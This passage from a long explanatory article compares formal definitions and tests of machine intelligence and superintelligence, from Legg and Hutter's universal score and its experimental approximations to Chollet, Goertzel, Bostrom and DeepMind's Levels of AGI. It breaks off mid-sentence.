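Legg and Veness had expected this order. They used 10,000 samples in each test, except with MC-AIXI, which was too slow for that many, and reported approximate 95% confidence intervals. For an average reward on this scale, a plain random sample of 10,000 has a margin of error of at most about 2 points either way. They reduced the error further by running each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, and by sampling more from the kinds of program where results varied most.

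All the learning agents scored lower with fewer rounds, and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking because its complex model learns slowly. The ranking therefore depends partly on the length of the trial, which the tester has to choose, although Legg and Hutter had wanted a definition with no such settings.

The results changed little when Legg and Veness altered the number of symbols on the tape or the order of its outputs. But these were all variants of one language, and they acknowledged that they had only one data point on the choice of reference machine. Their learning agents were all general-purpose algorithms. The experiment shows that an approximation of the Legg-Hutter score can rank such algorithms sensibly, but it didn't include a person or a specialized program like Deep Blue.

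### People and Q-learning in the same environments

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues tested 20 people and a Q-learning program in the same environments, using a simplified version of the anytime test with no time limits. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department.

Each environment consisted of three to nine connected cells. Two objects, called Good and Evil, moved between the cells in a repeating pattern and left rewards and penalties where they went. The player had to work out which was which and then follow Good. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols on a screen, while the program received the same information as data. Each player did seven exercises, with 350 moves in all.

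Q-learning averaged 0.259 (standard deviation 0.122) and the people averaged 0.237 (standard deviation 0.150). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval running from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09. This limits how much better the people could have been, but with only 20 people it doesn't prove that the two were equally good.

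The program had an advantage because the researchers had tuned it by trying 400 combinations of settings on similar environments. They suggested that the environments were too simple and gave people no chance to apply what they learned in one exercise to the next. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, so social skills were useless. Legg and Veness suspected that the random structure of the environments suited algorithms better than people.

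Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was not general enough, because they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent. A supporter of Legg and Hutter's definition could disagree, since Legg and Hutter had warned that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. But the prototype differed too much from their formula to show who is right. It generated its environments without a universal programming language, and those environments came in only seven sizes.

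The same test had worked better when the researchers compared only programs. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) report in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that Q-learning did worse as the environments became more complex, as it should, and that its scores differed reasonably from those of simpler baselines. A test can therefore rank one kind of agent correctly and still fail to compare different kinds. The researchers point out that IQ tests have the same weakness, because fairly simple programs can do well on them while bright small children fail.

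The researchers rejected the result because they already knew that people were more intelligent than Q-learning. Nobody could check the test this way for a machine far beyond human level.

### Transfer between discrete worlds

People may outperform simple programs largely because they use old knowledge in new situations. In *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) built a family of puzzles to measure this ability in a small neural network. They note that Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't specify a standard, computable set of tasks with explicit difficulty, and offer their puzzles as a concrete example of one.

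Each of Gangloff and Hůla's worlds is a 6 × 6 grid in which every row and column contains each number from 1 to 6 once. Each world also has two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. One rule might require each number in the bottom row to be three more than the number at the top of its column, with 1 following 6. They trained networks of about a million parameters on puzzles from hundreds of these worlds. One version received a symbolic description of the extra rules, another received two solved examples, and a third received only the puzzle. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles that each version completed without a mistake.

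| What was new in the test | Puzzle only | Description | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| A pairing of rules never trained together | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule, after training on related rules | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule, without training on related rules | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

The last two rows use the same test puzzles, whose rules link columns. In the last row, the training worlds contained no other rule that linked columns, and a correct description lowered accuracy. Gangloff and Hůla think the network relied on descriptions and had never learned to infer rules from the grid. When they hid the description in half of the training samples, accuracy in this case rose from 34.6% to 58.8%.

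A single average would hide these differences. The description version scores almost perfectly if the test contains only new combinations of familiar rules, but worse than a network with no information if the rules are unfamiliar enough. Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity, regardless of what the agent has seen in training, so a tester who wants to measure adaptability also has to know the agent's history. The study tested only one type of network and no language models. Its puzzles have no sequence of actions and rewards, so the percentages are not Legg-Hutter scores.

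### Language models

*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on new games that a language model had invented and coded, against opponents trained by playing against themselves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7–9% of their games, while models trained to reason at length before answering, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, averaged 31–36%. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. The method can supply an unlimited number of games, but they are drawn from the kinds of game a language model tends to produce, so their weights reflect human culture more than program length.

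Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, stayed closer to the theory but tested only prediction. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 symbols on a tiny universal machine. This let them calculate exactly what an ideal predictor that gives shorter programs more weight would predict after any series of examples. The predictor is a small, computable analogue of the mixture that AIXI uses.

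Across 105 setups, language models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly. But in 45 of the 46 setups that revealed the model's probabilities, those probabilities were further from the ideal predictor's than those of a simple formula that treats every symbol as a random keystroke. Larger models gave more correct answers, but their probabilities were no closer to the ideal. This doesn't show that the models reasoned badly, because Ozelim and Zenil told them that a fixed program had produced the examples but not which machine it ran on. Without that information, a model could reasonably assign high probability to different programs. The test therefore depends on the choice of reference machine as much as the Legg-Hutter score does.

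### Testing systems far above human level

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expected that people would need a test like theirs once machines had overtaken them, because a test of how well a machine imitates a person would then be useless. Random sampling of short programs is poorly suited to testing such machines. If a superintelligent machine and a merely very good one performed differently only in environments with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000, an AIQ test with 10,000 samples would include about one of those environments. The machines' true scores could differ by at most 0.02 points, far below the margin of error of about 2 points.

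A test could use harder environments, as the anytime test does when an agent succeeds. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that an environment with a long program may still be easy, because the agent may never reach its difficult parts. Legg and Veness found many BF programs of about 30 symbols incomprehensible, but a more intelligent agent might not earn much more reward in them.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, instead produces puzzles that are too hard for any existing person or AI system. He adapts his 1998 C-test, which used letter series such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. The new version uses a language model as the reference machine, which runs programs written as descriptions in ordinary language, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". To measure a puzzle's difficulty, he adds the information in a description, given the terms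 already shown, to the logarithm of the number of steps the model needs to carry it out, and takes the smallest total among descriptions that produce the sequence. The examiner can be weaker than the machine taking the test, because checking that a known description produces a sequence is much easier than discovering the description.

Twelve language models did worse as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The verified puzzles beyond the ability of the strongest model, GPT5Sol, spanned about 190 bits of difficulty. Each extra bit doubles the work of a systematic search through possible descriptions, so the hardest puzzles leave much room to measure improvement. The difficulties are upper bounds, however, so a machine that solved one of these puzzles might have found a simpler description that the examiner had missed.

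These puzzles could therefore provide evidence that a machine finds patterns far better than any person or current model, but they don't test whether it can act on what it finds. Legg and Veness had raised this objection to the original C-test, because an agent that only continues a sequence never has to decide what to explore.

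## Definitions based on learning and efficiency

Two agents that collect the same rewards get the same Legg-Hutter score, even if one needs a million times as much computing power or has every answer built in by its designers. Many researchers think intelligence means achieving a lot with little. They keep Legg and Hutter's idea of success across environments, but some count the resources an agent uses and others count how much knowledge and experience it needed.

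### Success with limited resources

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter included an earlier wording of this definition in their collection. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that "insufficient" means the system has too little memory and time, has to work in real time, and faces tasks its designers cannot specify in advance. To adapt, the system has to use past experience to predict the future and divide limited resources among unlimited demands.

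AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score, but it isn't intelligent by Wang's definition, because it has unlimited computing power. This fits the view that intelligence is a way of coping with limited resources. Wang's definition has no formula, however, so it can't rank two systems that both adapt. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, adds that Wang's "adaptation" refers more to effort than to outcome, so an intelligent system may still fail. Chen also objects that definitions based on adaptation count too many things as intelligent, such as tardigrades, tiny animals that survive freezing. This objection is weaker against Wang, since a tardigrade inherits its toughness rather than learning it from experience. In a survey that Chen cites, 56% of respondents agreed with Wang's definition, more than with any of the other eight.

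Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, changed Legg and Hutter's formula itself. He separated goals from environments and let the user choose the weights of both. In the notation of Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), an agent's *pragmatic general intelligence* is

$$\Pi(\pi)=\sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T}\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,V(\pi,\mu,g,T)$$

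Here ν is the weight of the environment μ, γ is the weight of the goal g in that environment, and V is the reward the agent can expect during the period T. The factor τ is 1 if the length of the period suits the goal and 0 if it doesn't. *Efficient pragmatic general intelligence* also divides each term by Q, the resources the agent uses:

$$\Pi_{\text{Eff}}(\pi)=\sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T,\,Q}\frac{\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,\eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)}{Q}\,V(\pi,\mu,g,T)$$

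The factor η is the probability that the agent uses the amount Q, which combines time, memory and energy in one number.

Goertzel describes the idea as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", but nothing in the formula favours complexity. A user who chose Legg and Hutter's weights would still favour simple environments. Being able to choose the weights does help with Hibbard's example of the self-driving car, because a good driving system can outrank AIXI if roads on Earth have most of the weight. However, two users with different weights may rank the same agents in opposite orders.

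Dividing reward by resources can also favor agents that achieve little but use very few resources. An agent that earns a reward of 0.9 with 1,000 units of resources scores 0.0009, while one that earns 0.1 with a single unit scores 0.1, more than a hundred times as much. A device as simple as a thermostat could therefore score very well. Goertzel mentions an alternative that treats reward and resource use as separate objectives, which avoids the problem but leaves many pairs of agents unranked.

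He also measures an agent's breadth separately, using *entropy*, a measure of how evenly something is spread. With eight equally weighted tasks, an agent that does equally well at all of them has a breadth of 3 bits, and one that succeeds at only one has a breadth of 0. This is useful for describing a machine that is much better at some tasks than others. But breadth doesn't measure ability, because an agent that does equally poorly at all eight tasks also gets 3 bits.

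Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" in a post of 28 October 2008. He had explained how to measure optimisation a day earlier in *Measuring Optimization Power*. An observer who knows an agent's preferences works out what share p of all possible outcomes the agent would like at least as much as the one it achieved. Its optimisation power, in bits, is then

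$$\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

*How to measure optimisation power* puts a one-in-a-million result at 19.9 bits of optimisation power. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarises the proposal to measure intelligence by dividing this power by the resources the agent needed, or by the optimisation that went into building it. Suppose two burglars each open a safe with 1,024 possible combinations, which takes 10 bits of optimisation. One tries 500 combinations, while the other listens to the lock and tries only five. They have the same optimisation power, but the second is a hundred times as efficient.

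Yudkowsky's measure uses the agent's own preferences, so it can give a high score to a machine that outwits everyone while ignoring the rewards in its environment. The Legg-Hutter score can't measure that machine's ability. But somebody has to find out what the agent prefers, and the agent's goal limits its score. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader imagined an AI that wants only to stop a certain coin from landing heads. It can never show more than about one bit of optimisation power, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a vast structure around a star to make sure. Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account and can then achieve far more than Einstein, though nobody would call him more intelligent.

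A third reader compared two ways of writing 10 million bits. Only two strings of that length alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, so producing one takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. Far more strings encode a pleasant song, so composing one takes fewer bits of optimisation, though it is much harder. The reply in the thread was that alternation would be the harder task for someone guessing blindly, and that it looks easy only because people immediately see the short program that produces it. This supports optimisation power as a measure of how unlikely a result is, but it doesn't answer the objection to efficiency, because a program of a few lines still gets an enormous number of bits for almost no resources. The measure therefore depends heavily on the requirement that optimisation be "cross-domain", and Yudkowsky gave no rule for choosing or combining domains.

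### Skill gained from experience

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task isn't evidence of intelligence, because a developer can "buy" as much skill as necessary with built-in knowledge or training data. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and takes account of three things:

- *Priors* (P) are the share of a task's solution that the system already contains before training.
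- *Experience* (E) is the relevant new information it receives in training, as a share of the solution.
- *Generalisation difficulty* (GD) is the share of the solution that is still missing if one combines the initial system with the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

Chollet measures all three with Kolmogorov complexity, relative to the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill. With the labels for system and task left out, his formula is

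$$I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T\in\text{scope}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p(C)\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

θ is the skill required at task T, and ω is the value people place on reaching it. The sum covers every course of training C that brings the system up to the required skill, weighted by its probability p(C).

Suppose that the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long and that two systems learn to solve it. One starts with 100 bits of the solution and gets 400 from experience, which leaves a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Its fraction is 0.5/0.5, or 1. The other starts with 900 bits and gets 50 from experience, which leaves a difficulty of 0.05. Its fraction is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05. The two systems are equally skilled, but the one that started with less is 19 times as intelligent on this task.

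Chollet's concept of generalisation difficulty conflicts with a simple use of Occam's razor. In one of his examples, a program learns to label points on a line from two cases, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that being ready for surprises requires keeping information that looked useless in the past.

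Chollet's definition handles collections of specialised programs much better than Legg and Hutter's. If engineers bundled a million programs like Deep Blue, the bundle could earn a good Legg-Hutter score without learning anything. Chollet would give it a score near zero, because its developers had supplied the solutions. He also turned the idea into a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), with 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three worked examples and assumes only knowledge that he thinks people are born with, such as what an object is.

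The definition works less well for knowledgeable systems. Chen points out that children learn some things faster than adults, so by this definition intelligence would decline with age. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence is nothing more than that. Chen's other main objection, that the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power, is wrong about data, because Chollet's formula lowers a system's score for every bit of useful data it needs. The formula does ignore computing power, although Chollet suggests ways to add it, along with time, energy and risk.

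Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. He rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale because he thinks researchers can currently make meaningful assessments only of tasks that matter to people.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that even Chollet gives too much weight to generality. The group includes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks. They argue that human intelligence is specialised, that an AI can be extremely useful without being general, and that AGI has no agreed definition.

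They argue that people seem general only because we define generality by what people can do. Evolution made people good at whatever survival required, such as walking and seeing, which are hard for computers, while chess is comparatively easy for them. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, and a program that beats him isn't particularly difficult to write. Chollet gives perhaps better evidence. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

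Goldfeder and colleagues say that a useful definition must be feasible, consistent and assessable. They reject definitions based on human abilities as inconsistent, because those abilities aren't general. They say OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to most economically valuable work, can't be assessed because the list of tasks keeps growing. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, since no system with finite resources can be strong in every computable environment. They support this with the no-free-lunch theorem and by arguing that a system that divides a finite supply of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

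This is a poor objection to Legg and Hutter. Their formula scores every agent, even one that fails almost everywhere, and sets no minimum score to pass, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The energy argument also assumes that a system can't use what it learns on one task for another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, though it can hurt when they compete.

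They propose to replace AGI with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills. They expect specialised systems to perform best, as AlphaFold did at predicting the shapes of proteins, and write that different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry. But they allow that a single system that looks general from the outside might match the specialists if it sends each task to a specialised part of itself.

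To reach SAI, they favour *self-supervised learning*, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and *world models*, which let it simulate the results of its actions. They doubt that models which generate text one piece at a time can manage long tasks, because errors accumulate. If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, a thousand steps will all succeed only about 37% of the time. This figure applies only if no errors are corrected, and a system that checks its work can correct some of them.

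SAI gives no credit for success in environments nobody cares about, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure does unless its weights are changed. But Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined and give no rule for comparing a system that learns surgery quickly with one that learns law quickly. SAI also has the fault they find in OpenAI's definition, because a tester would have to check every task humans can do. In their abstract, they set a less demanding standard than in their formal definition, requiring only "anything important".

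Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already rejected the claim that people aren't general. In December 2025 he wrote that brains are "extremely general" and that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

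Neither argument shows much about how general human intelligence is. Given enough time and memory, a 1980s games console could also compute anything computable, so this kind of generality can't be what makes brains special. Most possible problems have no pattern for any learner to find, so failing at them isn't a sign that people are specialised. The useful comparison is between people and other learners on problems that do have a pattern. Chollet's route-finding example is evidence of that kind, and so is the range of subjects that people have mastered without evolving for them.

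### Prediction and benefit

Chen's January 2026 paper compares six definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to environments, learning efficiently, and predicting. He judges them by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A good definition should stay close to ordinary usage, be exact, lead to further discoveries, and be simple, with simplicity the least important.

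Chen groups Legg and Hutter's definition with Wang's, under adaptation. He considers it simple but too broad, and objects that nobody can test an agent in every environment. Of the six approaches, he rates prediction highest, because predictions are easy to check and planning depends on them. Yet a weather-forecasting system predicts well without seeming intelligent, and a definition based on prediction doesn't distinguish a person who foresees rain and takes an umbrella from one who foresees it and leaves the umbrella at home.

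Chen therefore defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction", which he calls the *Extended Predictive Hypothesis*. For example, two people might both foresee a good olive harvest. One cuts back on oil until prices fall, while the other reserves the olive presses and rents them out at a profit. By this definition, the second is more intelligent. Unlike Legg and Hutter's score, the definition doesn't count rewards an agent earned by luck. But it has no formula, so it can't be used to rank a brilliant forecaster who profits little against a mediocre one who profits a lot.

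He concludes that current AI agents don't qualify, because they only react to inputs and have no benefit of their own to pursue. The claim that they only react applies much better to an image classifier than to an agent that makes a plan and revises it as results come in.

### A giant lookup table and a frozen model

These definitions differ on two hard cases. One is a table that lists the best response to every history an agent could meet in a human lifetime. The other is a *frozen* model, a neural network whose developers have finished training it, so it keeps nothing from one task to the next.

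| Definition | Giant lookup table | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Close to the highest possible score | Full credit for the rewards it earns |
| Wang | Not intelligent, because it lacks neither knowledge nor resources | Intelligent only as far as it adapts within a task |
| Goertzel, efficient version | Almost zero, because of its enormous memory | Can score high, because training costs don't count |
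| Yudkowsky | High if only running time counts, low if memory or construction counts | High if only running costs count, lower if training counts |
| Chollet | Almost zero, because it contains every solution at the start | A product of intelligence, not an intelligent system |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Appears to learn as fast as possible | Fails at any task it hasn't mastered and can't pick up on the spot |
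| Chen | Not intelligent, because it makes no predictions | Not intelligent, because it only reacts |

The table can pass for a fast learner because its response depends on everything that has happened so far. After a lesson in chess, it looks up a different entry and plays better. A tester who measures only the speed of learning therefore can't tell it from a real learner. To exclude it, a definition has to consider what is inside the system or the resources used to make it. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) does this by defining intelligence as a capacity, under limited resources, to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction and control. This definition rules out a large random table. A table of correct answers isn't random, but it should fail too because it hasn't compressed anything.

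Chollet calls a network that has finished training on a game a "skill program", and he calls the procedure that trained it the intelligent system. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model, which can learn a new task from examples in its instructions while its network stays fixed. If the model also keeps notes and uses them in later tasks, the model and its notes together seem to meet Chollet's description of an intelligent system, because experience changes their state.

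A person who can no longer form lasting memories is a similar case. She may still reason brilliantly for an hour at a time, and few people would say she has stopped being intelligent. This counts against any definition under which a frozen model has no intelligence, though it doesn't show that learning is irrelevant.

### What superintelligence would mean

Of these definitions, only SAI includes a threshold for superhuman ability, so the others need one based on a comparison with people. Under Wang's definition, a superintelligent machine would adapt far better than any person while still short of time and knowledge. Under Yudkowsky's, it would use the same resources as people to achieve much less likely outcomes than they can, across many domains. Under Chen's, it would predict more accurately than people and gain more from its predictions.

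Goertzel's two measures could disagree about whether a machine is superintelligent. Under the plain version, a machine qualifies if it far outscores people on the chosen goals. The efficient version, which also accounts for resources used, could make it impossible for a large computer to qualify. According to Legg's figures, a supercomputer in 2008 used 400,000 times as much power as a brain. If energy is the resource that counts and rewards can't exceed 1 per round, a person who averages more than 1/400,000 per round scores higher than that computer over the same period, even if the computer gets the maximum reward every time.

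SAI requires a machine to be able to exceed people at every human task, but sets no margin or deadline. A machine that is worse than people at everything when first switched on could qualify if it can learn to overtake them at each task.

Chollet expects that machines could surpass human intelligence by generalising better from the same information or by covering a broader range of tasks. He says a fair comparison measures how much experience a human and a machine each need to reach the same level of skill, not the highest skill each can reach. The tasks must be ones both can learn, and both must start with similar built-in knowledge. A machine that far surpassed everyone at everything after studying more than a person could in a thousand lifetimes would be ultraintelligent by Good's definition, but it might be less intelligent than a child by Chollet's.

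## Definitions that require exceeding humans in nearly all domains

Good's ultraintelligent machine has to far surpass every person at every intellectual activity. Later authors kept this kind of definition but relaxed parts of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among the fields. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) used the word for a general intellect that is vastly better than "the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". The best-known version is in his 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, which tentatively defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest"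 (quoted in Erler and Müller, *AI as IA*, 2025).

| Definition | How far ahead | Of whom | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | far | any man, however clever | all the intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 | much | the best human brains | practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2009 | vastly | the best human brains | every significant cognitive domain |
| Bostrom, 2014 | greatly | humans | virtually all domains of interest |

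Bostrom also replaced Good's "machine" with "intellect". In 1998 he wrote that this intellect could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and in an online *FAQ* that August he added a human brain with extra circuitry. He left open whether the intellect is conscious.

The change from "all" to "virtually all" solves a trivial problem by allowing exceptions for games like noughts and crosses. It also weakens Good's inference that his machine would design better machines. Bostrom made a similar inference in 2009, when he wrote that a superintelligence would "by definition" be much better at inventing than people. The 2014 wording doesn't guarantee this, because inventing could be one of the exceptions.

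Bostrom doesn't say how many exceptions "virtually all" allows. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, illustrates the definition with a diagram of a machine that is ahead of people in 17 of 20 domains. He then argues that software with extraordinary ability in biotechnology must exist before any superintelligence does, because a superintelligence has to excel in "all domains of interest". But he omits "virtually" here, and biotechnology could be one of the other three domains in his diagram, where the machine is not ahead.

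The change from "any man" to "humans" makes it unclear which humans a machine must exceed. Suppose that in every domain the median adult scores 100 and the best person 200. A machine that scores 180 throughout fails Bostrom's 1998 test because it is worse than the best human brains. It could pass his 2014 test if "humans" means typical adults. His earlier versions suggest that he meant the best people, but the 2014 wording doesn't require that reading.

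The domains in Bostrom's definition are broader than Good's intellectual activities. A machine that writes superb novels and poor limericks fails Good's test if writing limericks is an intellectual activity, but it may still greatly exceed people in literature. Bostrom's phrase "of interest" excludes pointless domains but doesn't specify whose interest counts. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) calls his definition "fuzzy" and recommends judging the risks of AI by performance on specific tasks, which are easier to define. Among the domains Bostrom discusses are "cognitive superpowers", the abilities that would speed up a machine's rise to superintelligence. A list of these would be much shorter than a list of everything that interests people.

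Bostrom also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligence. Erler and Müller cite Deep Blue and AlphaZero as examples. AlphaZero plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. Sotos prefers to call such systems "savants", a term he also applies to pocket calculators. His term is clearer, since the other usage would count calculators as superintelligent.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

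Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would finish ten years of thinking in less than nine hours. The outside world would seem very slow to it, and it might cope partly by being very small or living in a virtual world, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter.

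Whether such a mind greatly exceeds human performance depends on whether performance includes speed. Given an hour to prove a theorem, it would beat any person of similar ability. With no time limit, it might do no better than the person it resembles. If that person is an average mathematician, it may never prove some theorems.

A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". It can improve by adding members or organising them better. This form suits work that divides into parts. A thousand writers can produce an encyclopedia much faster than one, but they can't do much to speed up a proof in which every step depends on the one before. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, someone thinking ten times as fast might find a fact on the internet in a tenth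 of the time, while ten people searching separately would probably find it only a little sooner than one.

No existing company can be a collective superintelligence, because it would have to outperform itself. In 1998 Bostrom had excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do worse than a single human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

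A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". It can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, just as people can do things other animals can't. This form is the hardest to measure. A tester can time a fast mind and count the members of a group, but *Superintelligence 5* points out that it isn't obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of a mind by ten. *Building Safer AGI* proposes keeping AI at or below human level by restricting its memory, processing speed and electricity, but acknowledges that a machine limited to human speed could still be a quality superintelligence.

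Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence differ in their *direct reach*, the tasks each is good at itself. They have the same *indirect reach*, the tasks each could eventually do, because each could create the others. Like Good's argument, this one assumes that the intellect is good at designing minds.

### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), a group at Google DeepMind that included Legg, replaced words like "greatly" with percentiles. *Position* rates AI systems separately on *performance* (how well a system does a task compared with people) and *generality* (the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard).

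| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90% of the comparison group. From Level 2 upwards, Morris and colleagues choose that group separately for each task, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults fluent and literate in English.

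Each level has a narrow version, for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues classed the spelling checker Grammarly as Expert Narrow AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an example of Virtuoso Narrow AI. A system must reach the required level on most cognitive tasks to earn a general rating. In September 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so it counted as Emerging AGI.

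A general system at Level 5 is the nearest equivalent to Bostrom's superintelligence. It must outperform every human, which settles which humans it is compared with, but it can do so by any margin and only has to do so at "most" tasks. A machine that was slightly better than the world's best people at 60% of cognitive tasks would arguably qualify, though it would clearly fail Good's test and probably Bostrom's.

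The percentiles also mean different things in large and small groups. If only 50 people can read a certain dead language, a machine that reads it better than 49 of them is at the 98th percentile. It has to beat the last person to reach the 99th, so Levels 4 and 5 are practically the same for this task.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues treats generality as all or nothing. They proposed five levels of generality, based on the number and diversity of tasks a system masters. These levels would distinguish a machine that is superhuman at 60% of tasks from one that is superhuman at 99%, both of which the 2023 scheme classes as "general".

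### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

The Levels of AGI have no agreed set of tasks, so it is hard to say what "most" of them would be. In March 2026 another Google DeepMind group that included Legg proposed testing cognitive abilities instead. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties, based on research in psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic:

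- perception
- generation, which means producing outputs such as speech, text and movements
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

Problem solving and social cognition combine several of these.

A tester would give an AI system and a large sample of people the same wide range of unpublished tasks for each faculty, under the same conditions. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The result is a profile with ten scores, each showing what percentage of the sample the system beats.

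Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles for a system compared with a sample of people on ten faculties. A system below the median in one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median in all ten will probably do well in many real-world settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues do not set a threshold for superintelligence.

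Burnell and colleagues' comparison group would be a poor benchmark for superintelligence, because it is unlikely to include the best people at anything. On an IQ scale, about one adult in a thousand scores above 146, while the top person in the world would score about 195. A machine could therefore outscore everyone in a sample of a thousand and still be far below the best people alive. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample will capture the full range of human ability. They note that a tester could require a system to match the highest score in the sample, but that the uncertainty in that maximum is hard to measure.

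The framework also can't be used in full yet. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good existing tests are public, so a system may have seen the answers in training.

Percentiles also can't distinguish between two machines that both outperform every human. Legg preferred an absolute measure in 2007 for this reason.

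### Putting a number on "greatly"

The forecasting group AI Futures (December 2025) defines an artificial superintelligence as a machine that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

AI Futures measures these gaps in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread on a bell curve. It imagines drawing unlimited numbers of people from the process that produced the human population, as if from parallel Earths. The share of them that the machine beats gives its percentile, which converts into a number s of standard deviations above the median. A machine reaches the threshold when

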